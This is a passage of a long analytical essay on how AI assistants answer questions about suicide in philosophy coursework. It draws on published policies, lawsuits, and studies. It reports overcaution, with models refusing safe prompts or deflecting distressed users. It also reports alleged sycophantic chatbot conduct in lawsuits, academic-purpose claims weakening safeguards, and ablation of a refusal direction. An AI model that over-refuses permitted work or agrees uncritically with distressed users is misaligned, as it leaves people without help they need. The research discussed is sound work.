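| 0.15% | 2.6% | 0.02% |
| 0.5% | 8% | 0.05% |
| 2% | 27% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 67% | 1.2% |

If 0.5% of askers on a university tool and 10% on a companion app were in danger, the same flag would be correct for 8% of the askers it flagged on the university tool and 67% on the companion app. The 0.5% and 10% are also assumptions, but they show why a developer should not use one response everywhere.

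Multiplying the odds by 18 again for each additional sign would be a mistake. Someone in despair may express hopelessness, call themselves a burden and write about their own life in the same message. If these signs usually appear together, the second and third add little evidence of distress beyond the first.

The classifier in the example also misses 20 people, and real systems may miss even explicit statements. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new teen accounts linked to a parent's account, and no parental alert arrived. Ifeng's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026) ("OpenAI's first report on teenagers"), citing Reuters, reports OpenAI's reply that alerts can take hours to become active after accounts are linked, and that most of the tests had probably ended before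 then. Common Sense Media, the testers' parent organization, answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough. The dispute leaves unclear whether the system failed to detect the danger or failed to send the alert.

### When a step is worth taking

Whether 27% is high enough depends on what the assistant would do about it. Suppose a step costs *c* when a person does not need it and prevents harm *h* when they do. If the probability of danger is *p*, the expected cost of taking the step is (1 − *p*) × *c*, and the expected harm from not taking it is *p* × *h*. The step is worthwhile when *p* × *h* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*, which rearranges to:

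*p* > *c* / (*c* + *h*)

If we count the annoyance of one unnecessary gentle question as 1 unit of harm, then *c* is 1 for asking. If asking prevents 200 units of harm on average when someone is in danger, the threshold is 1/201, or about 0.5%. Refusing to discuss Seneca harms a student much more, perhaps 50 units, because they don't get their answer and may not come back. Refusing may also help a person in danger less than asking would, since it can feel like abandonment. If refusing prevents 50 units of harm on average, its threshold is 50/100, or 50%.

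On these assumed numbers, the assistant should gently question everyone in the flagged group, at 27%, but should not refuse to answer them because of the flag alone. It can answer unflagged people, at 0.2%, without asking. On the companion app, even unflagged people are above the threshold for a question, at 1.2%.

*h* is the harm that a particular step prevents, so it is small if the step doesn't help, even when a life is at stake. A life matters more than any number of essays, but that alone doesn't make *h* enormous or bring every threshold close to zero. The formula also compares each step only with doing nothing. If refusing prevented as much harm as asking, its threshold would be 50/250, or 20%, and the flagged group would exceed it. Asking would still be better, because it would prevent the same harm with a fiftieth of the downside. A developer who prefers refusal therefore needs evidence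 that refusing prevents more harm than asking.

Philosophy students need to discuss arguments about suicide, but they lose almost nothing if an assistant withholds practical information about it. The assistant can therefore decline to give that information on almost no evidence of distress, without first working out who is asking.

Involving another person requires stronger evidence than asking a question, because a mistaken alert reveals something private. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that can notify someone the user has chosen, but only after an automated system detects a serious concern and trained reviewers agree. The people in the most danger may also want such steps least, since Varadarajan and colleagues found that the preference for crisis escalation declined as the severity of people's conditions rose. Escalation may still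 help them, but people who fear it may stop saying how they feel.

### Whether asking does harm

The low threshold for asking a question assumes that asking is nearly harmless. Many people, including doctors, doubt this. *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?* (Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues, 2014) cites a survey of 103 general practitioners in England. A third of them believed that such questions could cause thoughts of self-harm.

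Dazzi and colleagues reviewed 13 papers, none of which found a statistically significant increase in suicidal ideation after people answered questions about it. In one trial, 1,172 high-school students answered questions about suicide while 1,170 others did not. Two days later, the students who had answered them were, if anything, less distressed.

Other reviews largely agree. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* found no significant harmful effect across 13 articles. *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide* (Blades, Stritzke and colleagues, 2018) combined 18 studies and found that suicidal ideation fell slightly, by 0.13 standard deviations, with a reduction nearly twice as large in adolescents as in adults. That figure comes from comparing people before and after they took part, and some of them might have improved anyway. Polihronis, Cloutier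 and colleagues pooled eight studies that compared people who were asked about suicide with people who were not. They found no significant effect on suicidal thoughts and behavior, self-injury or distress, but wanted more high-quality trials before drawing a firm conclusion.

Some people can feel worse even when the average doesn't show it. Dazzi and colleagues describe a study of 63 women with borderline personality disorder and a history of suicide attempts. Suicidality rose during 16.4% of the assessment sessions and fell during 17.5%.

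These studies are good evidence that asking someone about suicide doesn't put the idea into their head. But they mostly concern questions from researchers and clinicians, and an assistant could still do harm by asking and then replying badly to the answer.

Asking also produces better evidence than waiting for signs. In *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses*, a computer model that read people's written answers tended to miss suicidality, but it improved significantly when researchers added an explicit question about it. Part of the improvement came from the study's design, because the therapists who supplied the reference ratings had just assessed suicidality themselves. But stigma often keeps people from mentioning suicidal thoughts unless someone asks.

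A person may also hide suicidal thoughts when asked. In the study that Freedenthal cites, half of those who died by suicide had denied having such thoughts in their last week. If half of the people in danger in the example also said no, and everyone else truthfully said no, that answer would lower the probability of danger only from 27% to about 16%. The assistant should accept the answer politely and stay attentive.

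Many users will reply that they are asking for a class, and most of them are presumably telling the truth. But this doesn't rule out distress, because claims of an academic purpose have sometimes weakened chatbots' safeguards, and a student with a real assignment may also be in distress. If someone who mentioned an essay later writes that Seneca's letter describes their own life, the assistant should respond to that.

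## What the assistant should say

An assistant has to reply to the question about Seneca whether or not it has noticed a possible sign of distress. Developers give their models written instructions for both situations, and OpenAI and Anthropic publish much of theirs.

### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave, though OpenAI admits that the models do not yet fully behave this way. In the October edition, each rule has a level of authority. Nobody can override a "root" rule. A user can override a "user" rule by asking, and context alone can override a "guideline".

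The ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm is a root rule. It also applies when a user speaks indirectly, for example by saying that everyone would be better off without them, and the context strongly suggests a credible risk. The model should then be supportive, tell the user that people and resources can help, and urge them to get immediate help if the danger is imminent.

The rules that protect philosophical discussion rank below the root rule. Under the guideline "No topic is off limits", the model should never avoid a subject only because it is sensitive. Two user-level rules cover moral argument. By default, the model should set out the considerations without taking a stance on questions such as whether euthanasia should be legal, which is OpenAI's example. It should generally argue for any side on request. A bioethicist and a person in despair may both ask for the best case for suicide.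 Under this ranking, the model should write it for the bioethicist, but the root rule takes precedence when the context suggests a credible risk.

OpenAI also writes that a model supporting someone in distress "should never change or quit the conversation". Its examples of bad replies include one that changes the subject because the assistant is uncomfortable and one that tells a suicidal person to be positive.

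OpenAI has changed its rules for teenagers several times. In September 2025, Altman announced that ChatGPT would not discuss suicide with them, even in fiction, according to Dexerto's *ChatGPT will now contact police if it detects “imminent harm” from user*. The principles OpenAI published that December in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) are less absolute. They call for extra care when discussing suicide and put a teenager's safety first even when it conflicts with other goals. ChatGPT applies the teen rules when a user's age is uncertain, so some adult students will be subject to them until they verify their age.

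CDO Magazine reports that ChatGPT's limits for teenagers apply even when a request is "fictional, hypothetical, historical, or educational". But the limits it lists, such as those on roleplay, disordered eating and hiding unsafe behavior from parents, don't clearly rule out explaining Seneca for a class. In August 2026 OpenAI added that ChatGPT should not encourage teenagers to depend on it emotionally or imply that it has feelings.

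### Anthropic's rules

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), the long statement of values on which Anthropic trains its model Claude, generally favors good judgment over strict rules. One example is a rule that Claude should always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics. A model that follows this rule even when doing so doesn't help the person may learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person, and then behave that way elsewhere. The document also says that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe.

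Claude's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a user's first message, is more specific. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), dated 9 November, says that when someone asks about suicide for information or research, Claude should end its answer by noting that the topic is sensitive and offering to help find support, without listing services unless the person asks. Anthropic's *System Prompts* includes the same instruction, dated April, for an earlier model.

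This comes close to the kind of rule Askell and Carlsmith warn against. Anthropic could reply that Askell and Carlsmith also favor firm rules where mistakes are very serious, and that an offer is milder than a recommendation. But a student who gets the note with each of ten questions about Camus will probably stop reading it.

The November prompt, unlike the April one, includes an instruction for Claude to put the wellbeing of someone in distress before the task, because "a fluent and on-topic response can still cause harm". For example, an accurate lecture on Stoic ethics could harm a person who has just written that nothing matters.

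When someone asks Claude to argue for a position, Anthropic wants it to present the best case the position's defenders would make and finish with opposing views. Claude should decline only if the position is very extreme. It must also not write anything that reinforces self-destructive behavior, even on request. If the person is in distress, their wellbeing matters more than making the case.

Anthropic says in its published crisis protocol that the crisis banner can also appear when people want to help someone else or discuss media centered on suicide. A student who pastes in a page of *The Myth of Sisyphus* might therefore see both a banner and a closing note. Claude's users must be 18 or older. The published instructions are also incomplete. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Claude's explanation that its rules for ending a conversation are in a part Anthropic has not published.

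### The Raine complaint and California's law

In their amended complaint of October 2025, Adam Raine's parents allege that OpenAI weakened its rules before his death. They say that guidelines from 2022 required ChatGPT to decline questions about self-harm, and that in May 2024 OpenAI replaced this with an instruction to stay in the conversation and help the user feel heard. They also allege that in February 2025 OpenAI moved suicide from its list of prohibited subjects to a group of risky situations that call for care.

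*OpenAI vows to put teen safety first on ChatGPT* notes that OpenAI has denied the allegations in the case. OpenAI told the court that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. Even if that is right, the number of referrals doesn't show what else those replies contained.

The change the family describes could help or harm users, depending on how the model continues the conversation. Someone who discloses suicidal thoughts may be better off if the model listens than if it refuses to talk. But an instruction to keep talking is dangerous in a model that tends to agree with users, unless other rules make it challenge hopeless conclusions and refuse to give practical information about suicide methods.

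California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, which may or may not include general-purpose assistants. As enacted, the law requires companies to have and publish a protocol for preventing suicide content, and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. When a company knows a user is a minor, it must tell them they are talking to an AI and remind them at least every three hours to take a break. From July 2027, companies must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. People injured by a violation can sue.

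"Suicide content" could literally include a summary of Letter 70, but Anthropic's protocol covers only content that promotes or facilitates suicide. This narrower reading seems sensible because the duty to refer someone depends on what the user expresses, not on the topic. The law therefore doesn't require a helpline under every essay on Seneca, but it gives companies a reason to refer people too often, since a missed referral could lead to a lawsuit and an unnecessary one costs the company almost nothing.

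### How refusals feel

An unnecessary referral or refusal can still leave the user worse off. For *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who use language models for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 of them. The paper counts both a flat no and a polite change of subject as refusals.

Participants rated refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. The average was 3.64 among users and 4.07 among professionals, both close to the neutral midpoint of 4. The examples came from news stories and Reddit posts, where people mostly describe bad experiences, so ordinary refusals might score higher. Participants also rated the long-term effects (4.07) more favorably than the short-term ones (3.49). These figures don't support a claim that refusals usually harm people.

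The interviews show how some refusals hurt users. One woman felt shame the first time a chatbot told her that she had raised something inappropriate. A man said he felt as if he were "losing a friend". Another participant had a similar experience with a scholarly question, where such a reaction might be less expected than with a companion app. She was thinking about the ritual uses of a prayer when the chatbot said it could not break curses for her. It offered to discuss fiction instead, which she found insulting.

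The man who felt he was losing a friend later decided that ChatGPT had been right to send him to get help. He lives ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis center. A woman who feared that calling 988 could bring the police to her door found the same advice of little use. The professionals generally supported referrals despite these problems because they considered a chatbot's replies too unpredictable in a crisis. But one warned that a hopeless person might conclude that even the AI does not want to help.

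Gentle wording did not always help. One experienced user preferred a flat refusal because she could at least tell what had happened. A deflection in the chatbot's usual warm voice made her trust that voice less. Users also wanted the chatbot to ask what they meant before refusing, and to present the limit as its own instead of as their fault. Only six of the interviewees were users, all of whom already relied on chatbots for support, so the study can't show how common these reactions are. But it suggests that an assistant that stops discussing Seneca should say so.

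### Four policies compared

A developer could tell the assistant to refuse the whole subject and suggest a teacher or an encyclopedia. The best argument for this is that a model's judgment can fail, while a fixed refusal is easy to test and hard for a persistent user to wear down. The student can find the Stoic argument elsewhere in a few minutes, and the Habib family's lawsuit alleges harm from a philosophy lesson that continued too long. The case for refusal is strongest for young teenagers. For adults, a refusal also withholds Seneca's reasons for staying alive and all of Camus's argument against suicide, and it sends a person in despair to a book, where no one can notice that they need help.

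The assistant could instead answer every question and always add a helpline. The helpline would reach even the people in danger whom a classifier misses, and anyone else could ignore it. Because everyone would see it, nobody would be singled out. Anthropic also says that studies consistently find that crisis counseling reduces distress. The weakness of this policy is that adding a helpline doesn't change the rest of the answer, which could still make Seneca's death sound glorious. A developer who only checks whether answers include a helpline may not notice this problem.

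An assistant that answers as a scholar would, while watching for signs of distress, gives the student the best answer. This approach may also be best for a person in despair, because the assistant stays in the conversation and can respond to what they say next. But it works only if the assistant notices signs of distress and responds to them, which the Habib family alleges ChatGPT did not do. It also means that the assistant doesn't mention help to a user who shows no sign of distress.

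Stephanie Gray wants OpenAI to end a conversation whenever suicide comes up. The best argument for this, unlike the argument for refusing, concerns conversations that have already gone wrong. After months of pet names and romantic talk about death, a model's next reply is likely to continue in the same way, so the chatbot is poorly suited to handle a crisis it may have helped create. A court can also order a chatbot to end such conversations and check that it does. But an automatic cutoff at any mention of suicide would stop the student at the first message and abandon other people just as they disclose suicidal thoughts. They could then open a new chat, having learned not to mention suicide.

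A developer could get much of the benefit of ending the conversation by having the assistant end the role-played relationship and keep talking with the user. A short note about the risk would replace the months of earlier messages the assistant had been working from. The assistant would have to explain the change, since Tang and colleagues found that a sudden switch to an impersonal voice can itself feel like a loss.

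For adults, the best default is the third policy combined with the second policy's brief offer of support early in the conversation. The assistant should refuse to give anyone practical information about suicide methods. With teenagers, it should explain assigned texts but stop debating sooner than it would with adults. If tests showed that a model could not reliably detect distress in long conversations, its developer would have a good reason to restrict the subject until it could.

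### Four model replies

Suppose first that a student asks for help with an essay on Seneca's argument in Letter 70. The assistant could write:

> Seneca argues that life is good only if it is lived well. So he thinks a wise person considers the quality of their life rather than its length, and may decide to end it when repeated troubles destroy their peace of mind. He connects this with freedom, partly because he thinks people who know they can choose death have less to fear from a tyrant. Your essay could compare this with his other letters. Here he says that a person's death need be acceptable only to that person, but in Letter 104 he says a good person should sometimes stay alive for the people who love them. He also trusts people to judge their own future, which is hard to do in despair. In Letter 78 he remembers wanting to die when he was ill, and says that his friends helped him recover.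 It's a heavy letter to spend an evening with, and if any of it feels personal, we can talk about that too.

The reply answers the question and gives the student a contradiction to write about. It leaves out how anyone died, as safe messaging guidelines recommend. The last two sentences serve roughly the same purpose as Anthropic's closing note, but they invite the student to talk instead of issuing a warning. The assistant should include an invitation like this once, not after every follow-up question.

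In the second case, a bioethicist preparing a debate asks for the strongest case for rational suicide:

> Defenders of this view start with a competent person who is dying, whose suffering medicine can't relieve, and who has wanted to die for months. They argue that we already let this person refuse life-sustaining treatment, because only the patient can judge whether the time left is worth the suffering. If that judgment is rational when there is a treatment to refuse, they say, it is also rational when there is none. Depression can distort the judgment, which is a reason to assess people carefully, but that doesn't show that everyone who wants to die is depressed. Your opponent will probably cite Velleman, who denies that a person's good can justify destroying the person. Disability advocates will ask why the same wish is treated as a crisis in one patient and as a considered choice in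 another. The argument is also weak wherever the prognosis is uncertain, so it doesn't apply to someone in a suicidal crisis.

This reply takes a side because the bioethicist asked it to. It describes the person the argument is about, which makes the argument stronger and harder for a despairing reader to apply to themselves. The assistant can't check that the user is a bioethicist, so it should write only what would be acceptable if the claim were false. It should decline a request to address the argument to somebody who is hesitating, because a debate doesn't need that. The reply has no closing offer, although Anthropic's rule would call for one. Adding one would be reasonable and would barely inconvenience the bioethicist.

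In the third case, someone reading Camus says that life feels pointless:

> That sounds like a hard time to be reading Camus. Has life felt pointless since you started the book, or for longer than that? If the book raised the question for you, Camus's answer may help. He thought a life without built-in meaning can still be worth living, much as a friendship can be worth having without serving any purpose in the universe. If you've been feeling low for a while, an argument probably won't help much, and we can put the book aside and talk about how you've been feeling. If any of this includes thoughts of ending your life, you can say so plainly here. In the US, you can also call or text 988 at any hour.

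The statement is ambiguous, and even a slight concern justifies a gentle question, so the assistant asks one. It also says something about Camus, because someone with only a philosophical question would find it evasive to leave him out. The reply includes the 988 number in case the person leaves without answering. OpenAI's sample reply describes 988 as confidential, but Tang and colleagues point out that crisis lines may involve the police when they detect imminent risk. Anthropic tells Claude not to make firm promises about confidentiality, which is the better rule because a broken promise could stop someone from calling again.

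In the last case, a 15-year-old asks whether the Stoics would approve of their leaving:

> When you say "leaving", do you mean ending your life? You can answer plainly. If it's yes or maybe, I don't want you to be alone with this. I want you to go to an adult you trust now, or call one, and say, "I'm thinking about suicide and I need you to stay with me." If that's hard to say out loud, I can help you put it in a text. In the US, you can call or text 988 at any hour. If you might hurt yourself soon, I want you to call emergency services. If you're in another country, you can tell me which one and I'll look for the helpline there. I'm not going to judge your life by Stoic rules, but when a friend of the Stoic teacher Epictetus decided to die, Epictetus argued with him until he changed his mind. We can keep talking while you reach someone.

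The word "leaving" could refer to a school or a home, and if it does, the teenager can easily clear up the misunderstanding. The assistant asks directly because research gives little reason to fear that the question will do harm. Anthropic tells Claude to avoid "safety assessment questions" when it suspects a crisis, and to express concern and offer resources instead. That guidance makes sense for a checklist about plans, which could feel like an interrogation and which a chatbot can't follow up as a clinician would, but less so for a single question about what someone meant. The assistant offers help without waiting for the answer, because people in danger often deny it.

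A flat statement that the Stoics would disapprove would misrepresent Seneca and invite the teenager to argue that their own case is an exception. The assistant instead says openly that it won't have that debate, and tells one true story that answers what the teenager is really asking. It doesn't say that it cares or is worried, because OpenAI's rules for teenagers prohibit implying that ChatGPT has feelings. It also doesn't promise secrecy. OpenAI may notify a linked parent and has said that it may involve law enforcement in rare cases of acute distress, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it is rolling out new safety measures for ChatGPT users*.

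### Taking sides and leaving the debate

If a bioethicist asks for a one-sided case for suicide, an assistant can reasonably write it once, with the objections after it. Hume's essay is one-sided too, and students learn to answer arguments by studying their strongest versions. Some people will think an assistant should never write such a case, because a reader could copy the argument without the objections, and an assistant can produce a more persuasive version each time someone asks. The repeated rewriting seems more dangerous than the first version, so an assistant can reasonably become more reluctant if the user keeps asking for something harder to resist without showing any interest in the objections.

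It is harder to say whether the assistant should give its own opinion. OpenAI wants its models to take no stance by default on questions like euthanasia, while Anthropic allows that Claude may have opinions on contested political topics but tells it to be cautious about sharing them. One reason for restraint is that a single model's opinion would reach more people than any philosopher's. Another is that a sycophantic model might tell a hopeful student that suicide is never justified and a despairing one that it sometimes is, and each would take the answer as an independent judgment.

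The assistant can stay neutral on the philosophical question without being neutral about whether the user lives. If someone in despair asks whether they should die, a balanced survey of views can sound like permission. The assistant should say that it wants them to get through this, or, with a teenager, that they deserve help to get through it. If a user demands a simple yes or no on whether suicide is ever acceptable, the assistant should not give one, because a suicidal reader could take a bare "yes" as permission. The assistant should respond differently to someone who is dying and considering a legal assisted death. Pressing that person to live would be as presumptuous as pressing them to die. They need accurate information and people to talk to.

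The assistant should stop debating when the user's own life becomes the subject, because continuing would treat that life as an exercise. A user is no longer discussing philosophy when they ask for permission, say when something will happen, or answer every objection with another reason why they personally are beyond help. Using the word "I" is not enough reason to stop.

This fits the purpose of OpenAI's rule against changing the conversation, even if it seems to breach the rule, because the rule is meant to keep a model from turning away from someone's pain and the assistant is responding to that pain. The assistant should also keep disagreeing with the user. ChatGPT apparently helped the woman whom Freedenthal describes by disputing her reasons one at a time. The assistant should stop discussing whether suicide could be justified for someone like the user, but it can still question the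 belief that nothing will change or that everyone would be better off. If the user replies that the question really was for an essay, the assistant can return to Seneca without making them prove it.

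## Training a model to respond to context

A rule about when an assistant should stop debating Seneca's views on suicide has no effect until a developer builds it into the model or its surrounding software.

### From a written rule to behavior

One rule is that an assistant should ask what a user means if they write that nothing matters and then ask about Seneca. To teach this, a developer can start with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. A clinician might write a good reply to this user, and a philosopher might write one to a student with the same question. They would also write a rubric listing what graders should reward and penalize, because no collection of examples can cover every way people express despair.

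If the training examples are too similar, the model copies their pattern and ignores the context. *PsychoSafe* (Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned the open-weight model Qwen 3.5 27B on about 7,000 prompts about suicide, drugs, violence, weapons and sexual crimes, paired with just 14 handwritten replies, all supportive refusals. The model then answered almost every new prompt on these subjects with a refusal and a suggestion to seek outside help. But its replies became less relevant, partly because it treated some factual or harmless prompts as crises. This is unsurprising, because the training included no prompts on these subjects that deserved an ordinary answer.

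Developers also collect preference data by asking people to compare two answers to the same message and choose the better one. A scoring system based on those choices can grade the model's new answers during reinforcement learning. Anthropic says that it combines people's preferences with data it generates from its own ideas about Claude's character, and that in-house experts advise on sensitive conversations. The choice of raters matters because someone who has never worked with suicidal patients may prefer the most soothing reply, and the model will learn to give replies like it.

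A system prompt is quicker to change than a model's training. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, released in 2026, handled some discussions of suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models. It largely dealt with this by updating the system prompt on its own website while it worked on the training of later models. But that fix doesn't apply when people use these models through another company's app, which supplies its own instructions.

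Instructions can also make a model too cautious. Barmina and colleagues wrote a system prompt that told the original Qwen model how to refuse supportively and to treat educational questions as ordinary ones. They tested it on XSTest, which includes 250 safe prompts that look unsafe. With this system prompt, the model refused 24.0% of the safe prompts, up from 13.2%, but it also refused more of the unsafe ones, 78.5% instead of 59.0%. The fine-tuned model refused only 3.6% of the safe prompts, but it also refused only 17.0% of the unsafe ones, so it had not become better at telling them apart.

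A classifier works separately from the model that writes the answers. Anthropic's classifier, which also flags fiction about suicide, can't fix a bad answer, but it can add a crisis banner with helplines from ThroughLine, whose directory covers more than 170 countries. OpenAI uses classifiers to block replies that go against the model's safety training. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI admitted that some replies got through, usually because the classifier had underestimated how serious they were.

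### One question in two contexts

A developer can teach a model to use context by training it on pairs of conversations that differ only in the detail that should change the answer. For example, the user in each conversation might ask why Seneca thought a wise person may end their own life, one after mentioning an essay due on Friday and the other after writing that nothing matters any more.

Suppose graders score each reply from 0 to 1 on three criteria: how well it explains Seneca, how cautious it is about anything that could harm a suicidal reader, and how well it supports the user. The rubric for the student gives these criteria weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The rubric for the user who disclosed distress gives them weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. With invented but plausible scores, three possible replies would compare as follows:

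| Reply | Explanation | Caution | Support | Total for the student | Total after the disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal with a helpline number | 0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Full explanation of Seneca | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| Gentle question, short explanation and offer of help | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.56 | 0.90 |

For example, the full explanation scores 0.7 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.84 in the student's conversation, while the gentle question scores highest after the disclosure. The question about Seneca is the same in both conversations, so the model must use what the user wrote before it to get the highest score in each.

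If the developer rewarded only caution, refusal would score highest in both conversations, at 1.0. The model would have no reason to use the earlier message, and refusing would be its best response to any question about suicide. Adding more conversations with students would not help, because refusal would score highest in those too. The developer has to reward the model for answering.

A weighted sum can also favor a dangerous reply. A reply that explained Seneca perfectly but also described a suicide method might score 1.0 for explanation and 0 for the other two criteria. In the student's conversation it would total 0.70, more than the gentle question. A good explanation shouldn't offset that failure, so the developer needs a rule that any reply with practical information about suicide scores zero overall.

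The model could also learn a shortcut from the pairs, such as explaining everything to anyone who mentions an essay. To prevent this, the developer can include conversations with a student who quotes "nothing matters" from a novel, a person in despair who never says anything so explicit, and a distressed student with a real essay to write. Half of the conversations in the pairs contain a disclosure, but probably only a small share of real askers make one. A model trained mostly on these pairs might suspect distress too readily when the signs are ambiguous, so it also needs plenty of ordinary coursework questions.

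### Safe completions

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes training that OpenAI used for GPT-5, including a reward that gives dangerous answers no credit for being useful. The researchers first show a model the written policy for a type of request and have it reason about the policy before answering. They then train on those answers without showing the policy, so that the model learns to apply it from memory. The model can answer directly, give a general answer without dangerous detail, or decline and suggest something else.

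In the reinforcement learning that follows, each answer gets a score from 0 to 1 for helpfulness (*h*) and another for safety (*s*), and the reward is their product:

*r* = *h* × *s*

A reply with a serious violation has a safety score of 0, so it gets no reward however helpful it is. A bare refusal may be perfectly safe but gets little reward because it doesn't help. Helpfulness includes support for the user's wellbeing, so a kind reply to a disclosure can get a high reward even if it says little about Seneca.

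Yuan and colleagues compared a refusal-trained model with a safe-completion version that was meant to differ only in its safety training. Human reviewers rated the two about equally safe on requests related to illegal behavior. They found the safe-completion version's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained version's in 30%. The wider tests also covered erotic content, hate speech and private information, but not self-harm.

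Training that focuses on an answer's content works well for practical information about suicide, which an assistant should withhold from everyone. It works less well for an explanation of Seneca's Letter 70, because the safety score would have to depend on the whole conversation.

### When a model refuses less

A model that refuses people in distress may need to do more than refuse less often. Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Risk and Refusal* on eight models, using 1,504 posts from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts, 1,500 posts from a dataset for detecting self-harm, and 243 posts about self-harm from X.

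Each model answered the posts under four conditions. At baseline, it received only the post and a request to be kind and helpful. The second condition added labels for the post, such as loneliness or feeling like a burden for Reddit posts and only self-harm for the others. The third replaced the labels with a response protocol that clinicians had helped develop, and the fourth included both. A judge model, which is a language model that grades another model's answers, checked whether each reply engaged with the person and whether it had any of 29 faults, including inattention, inaccurate information and uncritical agreement. The table shows the percentage of replies to the Reddit posts that had at least one fault and the percentage that refused to engage, either openly or by offering only a referral or generic sympathy.

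| Model | Faults: baseline | Faults: labels | Faults: protocol | Refusals: baseline | Refusals: labels | Refusals: protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.4 | 56.7 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 63.9 | 62.6 | 5.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Phi-4-mini | 49.3 | 59.4 | 5.2 | 21.5 | 18.6 | 10.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48.8 | 49.9 | 2.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.5 | 71.8 | 2.6 | 12.9 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
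| Gemma-3-27B | 51.7 | 64.4 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 26.5 | 26.7 | 2.8 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 17.8 | 18.6 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Most of the models rarely refused, but their replies often had faults. MedGemma refused only 0.7% of the Reddit posts, but 63.9% of its replies had a fault, mainly inattention to what the person had written. Telling a model that a person may be suicidal evidently isn't enough to make it respond well. Labels that did so made Llama engage much more often, but its faults also increased. On the posts from X, the label cut Gemma's inattention from 11.9% to 6.2% of replies but raised inaccurate information from 13.6% to 63.2%. Inaccurate information across the study included unsuitable support services and inappropriate advice to escalate.

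In a crisis, the protocol has the model express concern, acknowledge the person's distress, mention emergency services and 988, encourage them to contact someone they trust, and ask whether they are safe. The reply must stay under about 150 words and contain no general advice. One level lower, the model asks directly about thoughts of suicide and may offer a simple way of coping. If there is little sign of danger, it helps with what the person asked and doesn't raise suicide unnecessarily. The protocol significantly reduced faults in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset when used alone, and in all 24 when used with labels.

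Goel and colleagues also looked inside the models for a pattern that tends to accompany refusal. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers. The researchers averaged a model's numbers for ordinary harmful instructions and subtracted the average for harmless ones, which gave them a pattern called a direction. They left out instructions about suicide. In Phi and Llama, the direction still predicted fairly well which people in distress the model would refuse. The mechanism that makes these models decline harmful requests may also make them turn away people who need support.

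The researchers then removed this direction while Phi and Llama wrote their answers. They tested each model on all the posts it had refused and an equal number it had answered, so the starting rates are higher than in the table. On the Reddit posts, Llama's refusals fell from 34.0% to 0.3%, but the share of its replies with faults rose from 48.2% to 71.9%. Phi's refusals fell from 35.3% to 18.6%, while its share of replies with faults rose from 44.7% to 71.4%. Faults increased in five of the six combinations and stayed the same in the other. Both models also mentioned suicide or self-harm less often.

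The reverse experiment supports this. The researchers gave Phi the protocol and the labels, then restored the part of the refusal direction that those inputs had reduced. Refusals rose from 1.7% to 10.5%, but only 3.7% of replies had faults. The protocol therefore also improved the answers in ways other than reducing refusals. The result is less clear for Llama, because random changes of the same size had similar effects.

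The protocol would probably improve replies to real people less than the huge measured improvement suggests. A short reply that follows a script has fewer opportunities for the faults the judge model counted, and nobody measured whether people felt helped. The protocol also contradicts itself, since it has the model describe 988 as confidential but forbids it to promise confidentiality. More importantly for discussions of philosophy, every post came from a collection of disclosures and each model replied only once, so the study doesn't show whether the protocol would make a model treat an essay question about Seneca as a crisis.

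A developer could find out by giving a model the protocol and contrasting pairs. If the students still got proper answers, the developer could train the model on the best replies without showing it the protocol, much as Yuan and colleagues did with OpenAI's policies.

### OpenAI's retraining with clinicians

OpenAI has involved clinicians on a much larger scale. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners contributed to an update of ChatGPT's default model, deployed on 3 October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). They wrote ideal replies, rated the safety of the models' replies, or advised on the approach. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies, asked outside experts to check them, and used them to train and grade the model.

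OpenAI estimates that replies falling short of its guidelines became 65% less common in real conversations about suicide and self-harm. On more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations, an automated grader found that the share of acceptable replies rose from 77% to 91%, which means about 61% fewer failures. Clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable replies from the newer model than from GPT-4o.

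These are large improvements by OpenAI's own standards, but clinicians don't fully agree on those standards. They agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply about mental health, emotional reliance or suicide was desirable. Two people guessing at random between yes and no would agree half the time. A score of 91% means the replies usually matched OpenAI's guides, but many clinicians might still object to some of them. It would be useful to know where the clinicians disagreed. If half of them would let a distressed user keep discussing Camus and half would not, averaging their ratings would hide the need to choose between those two approaches.

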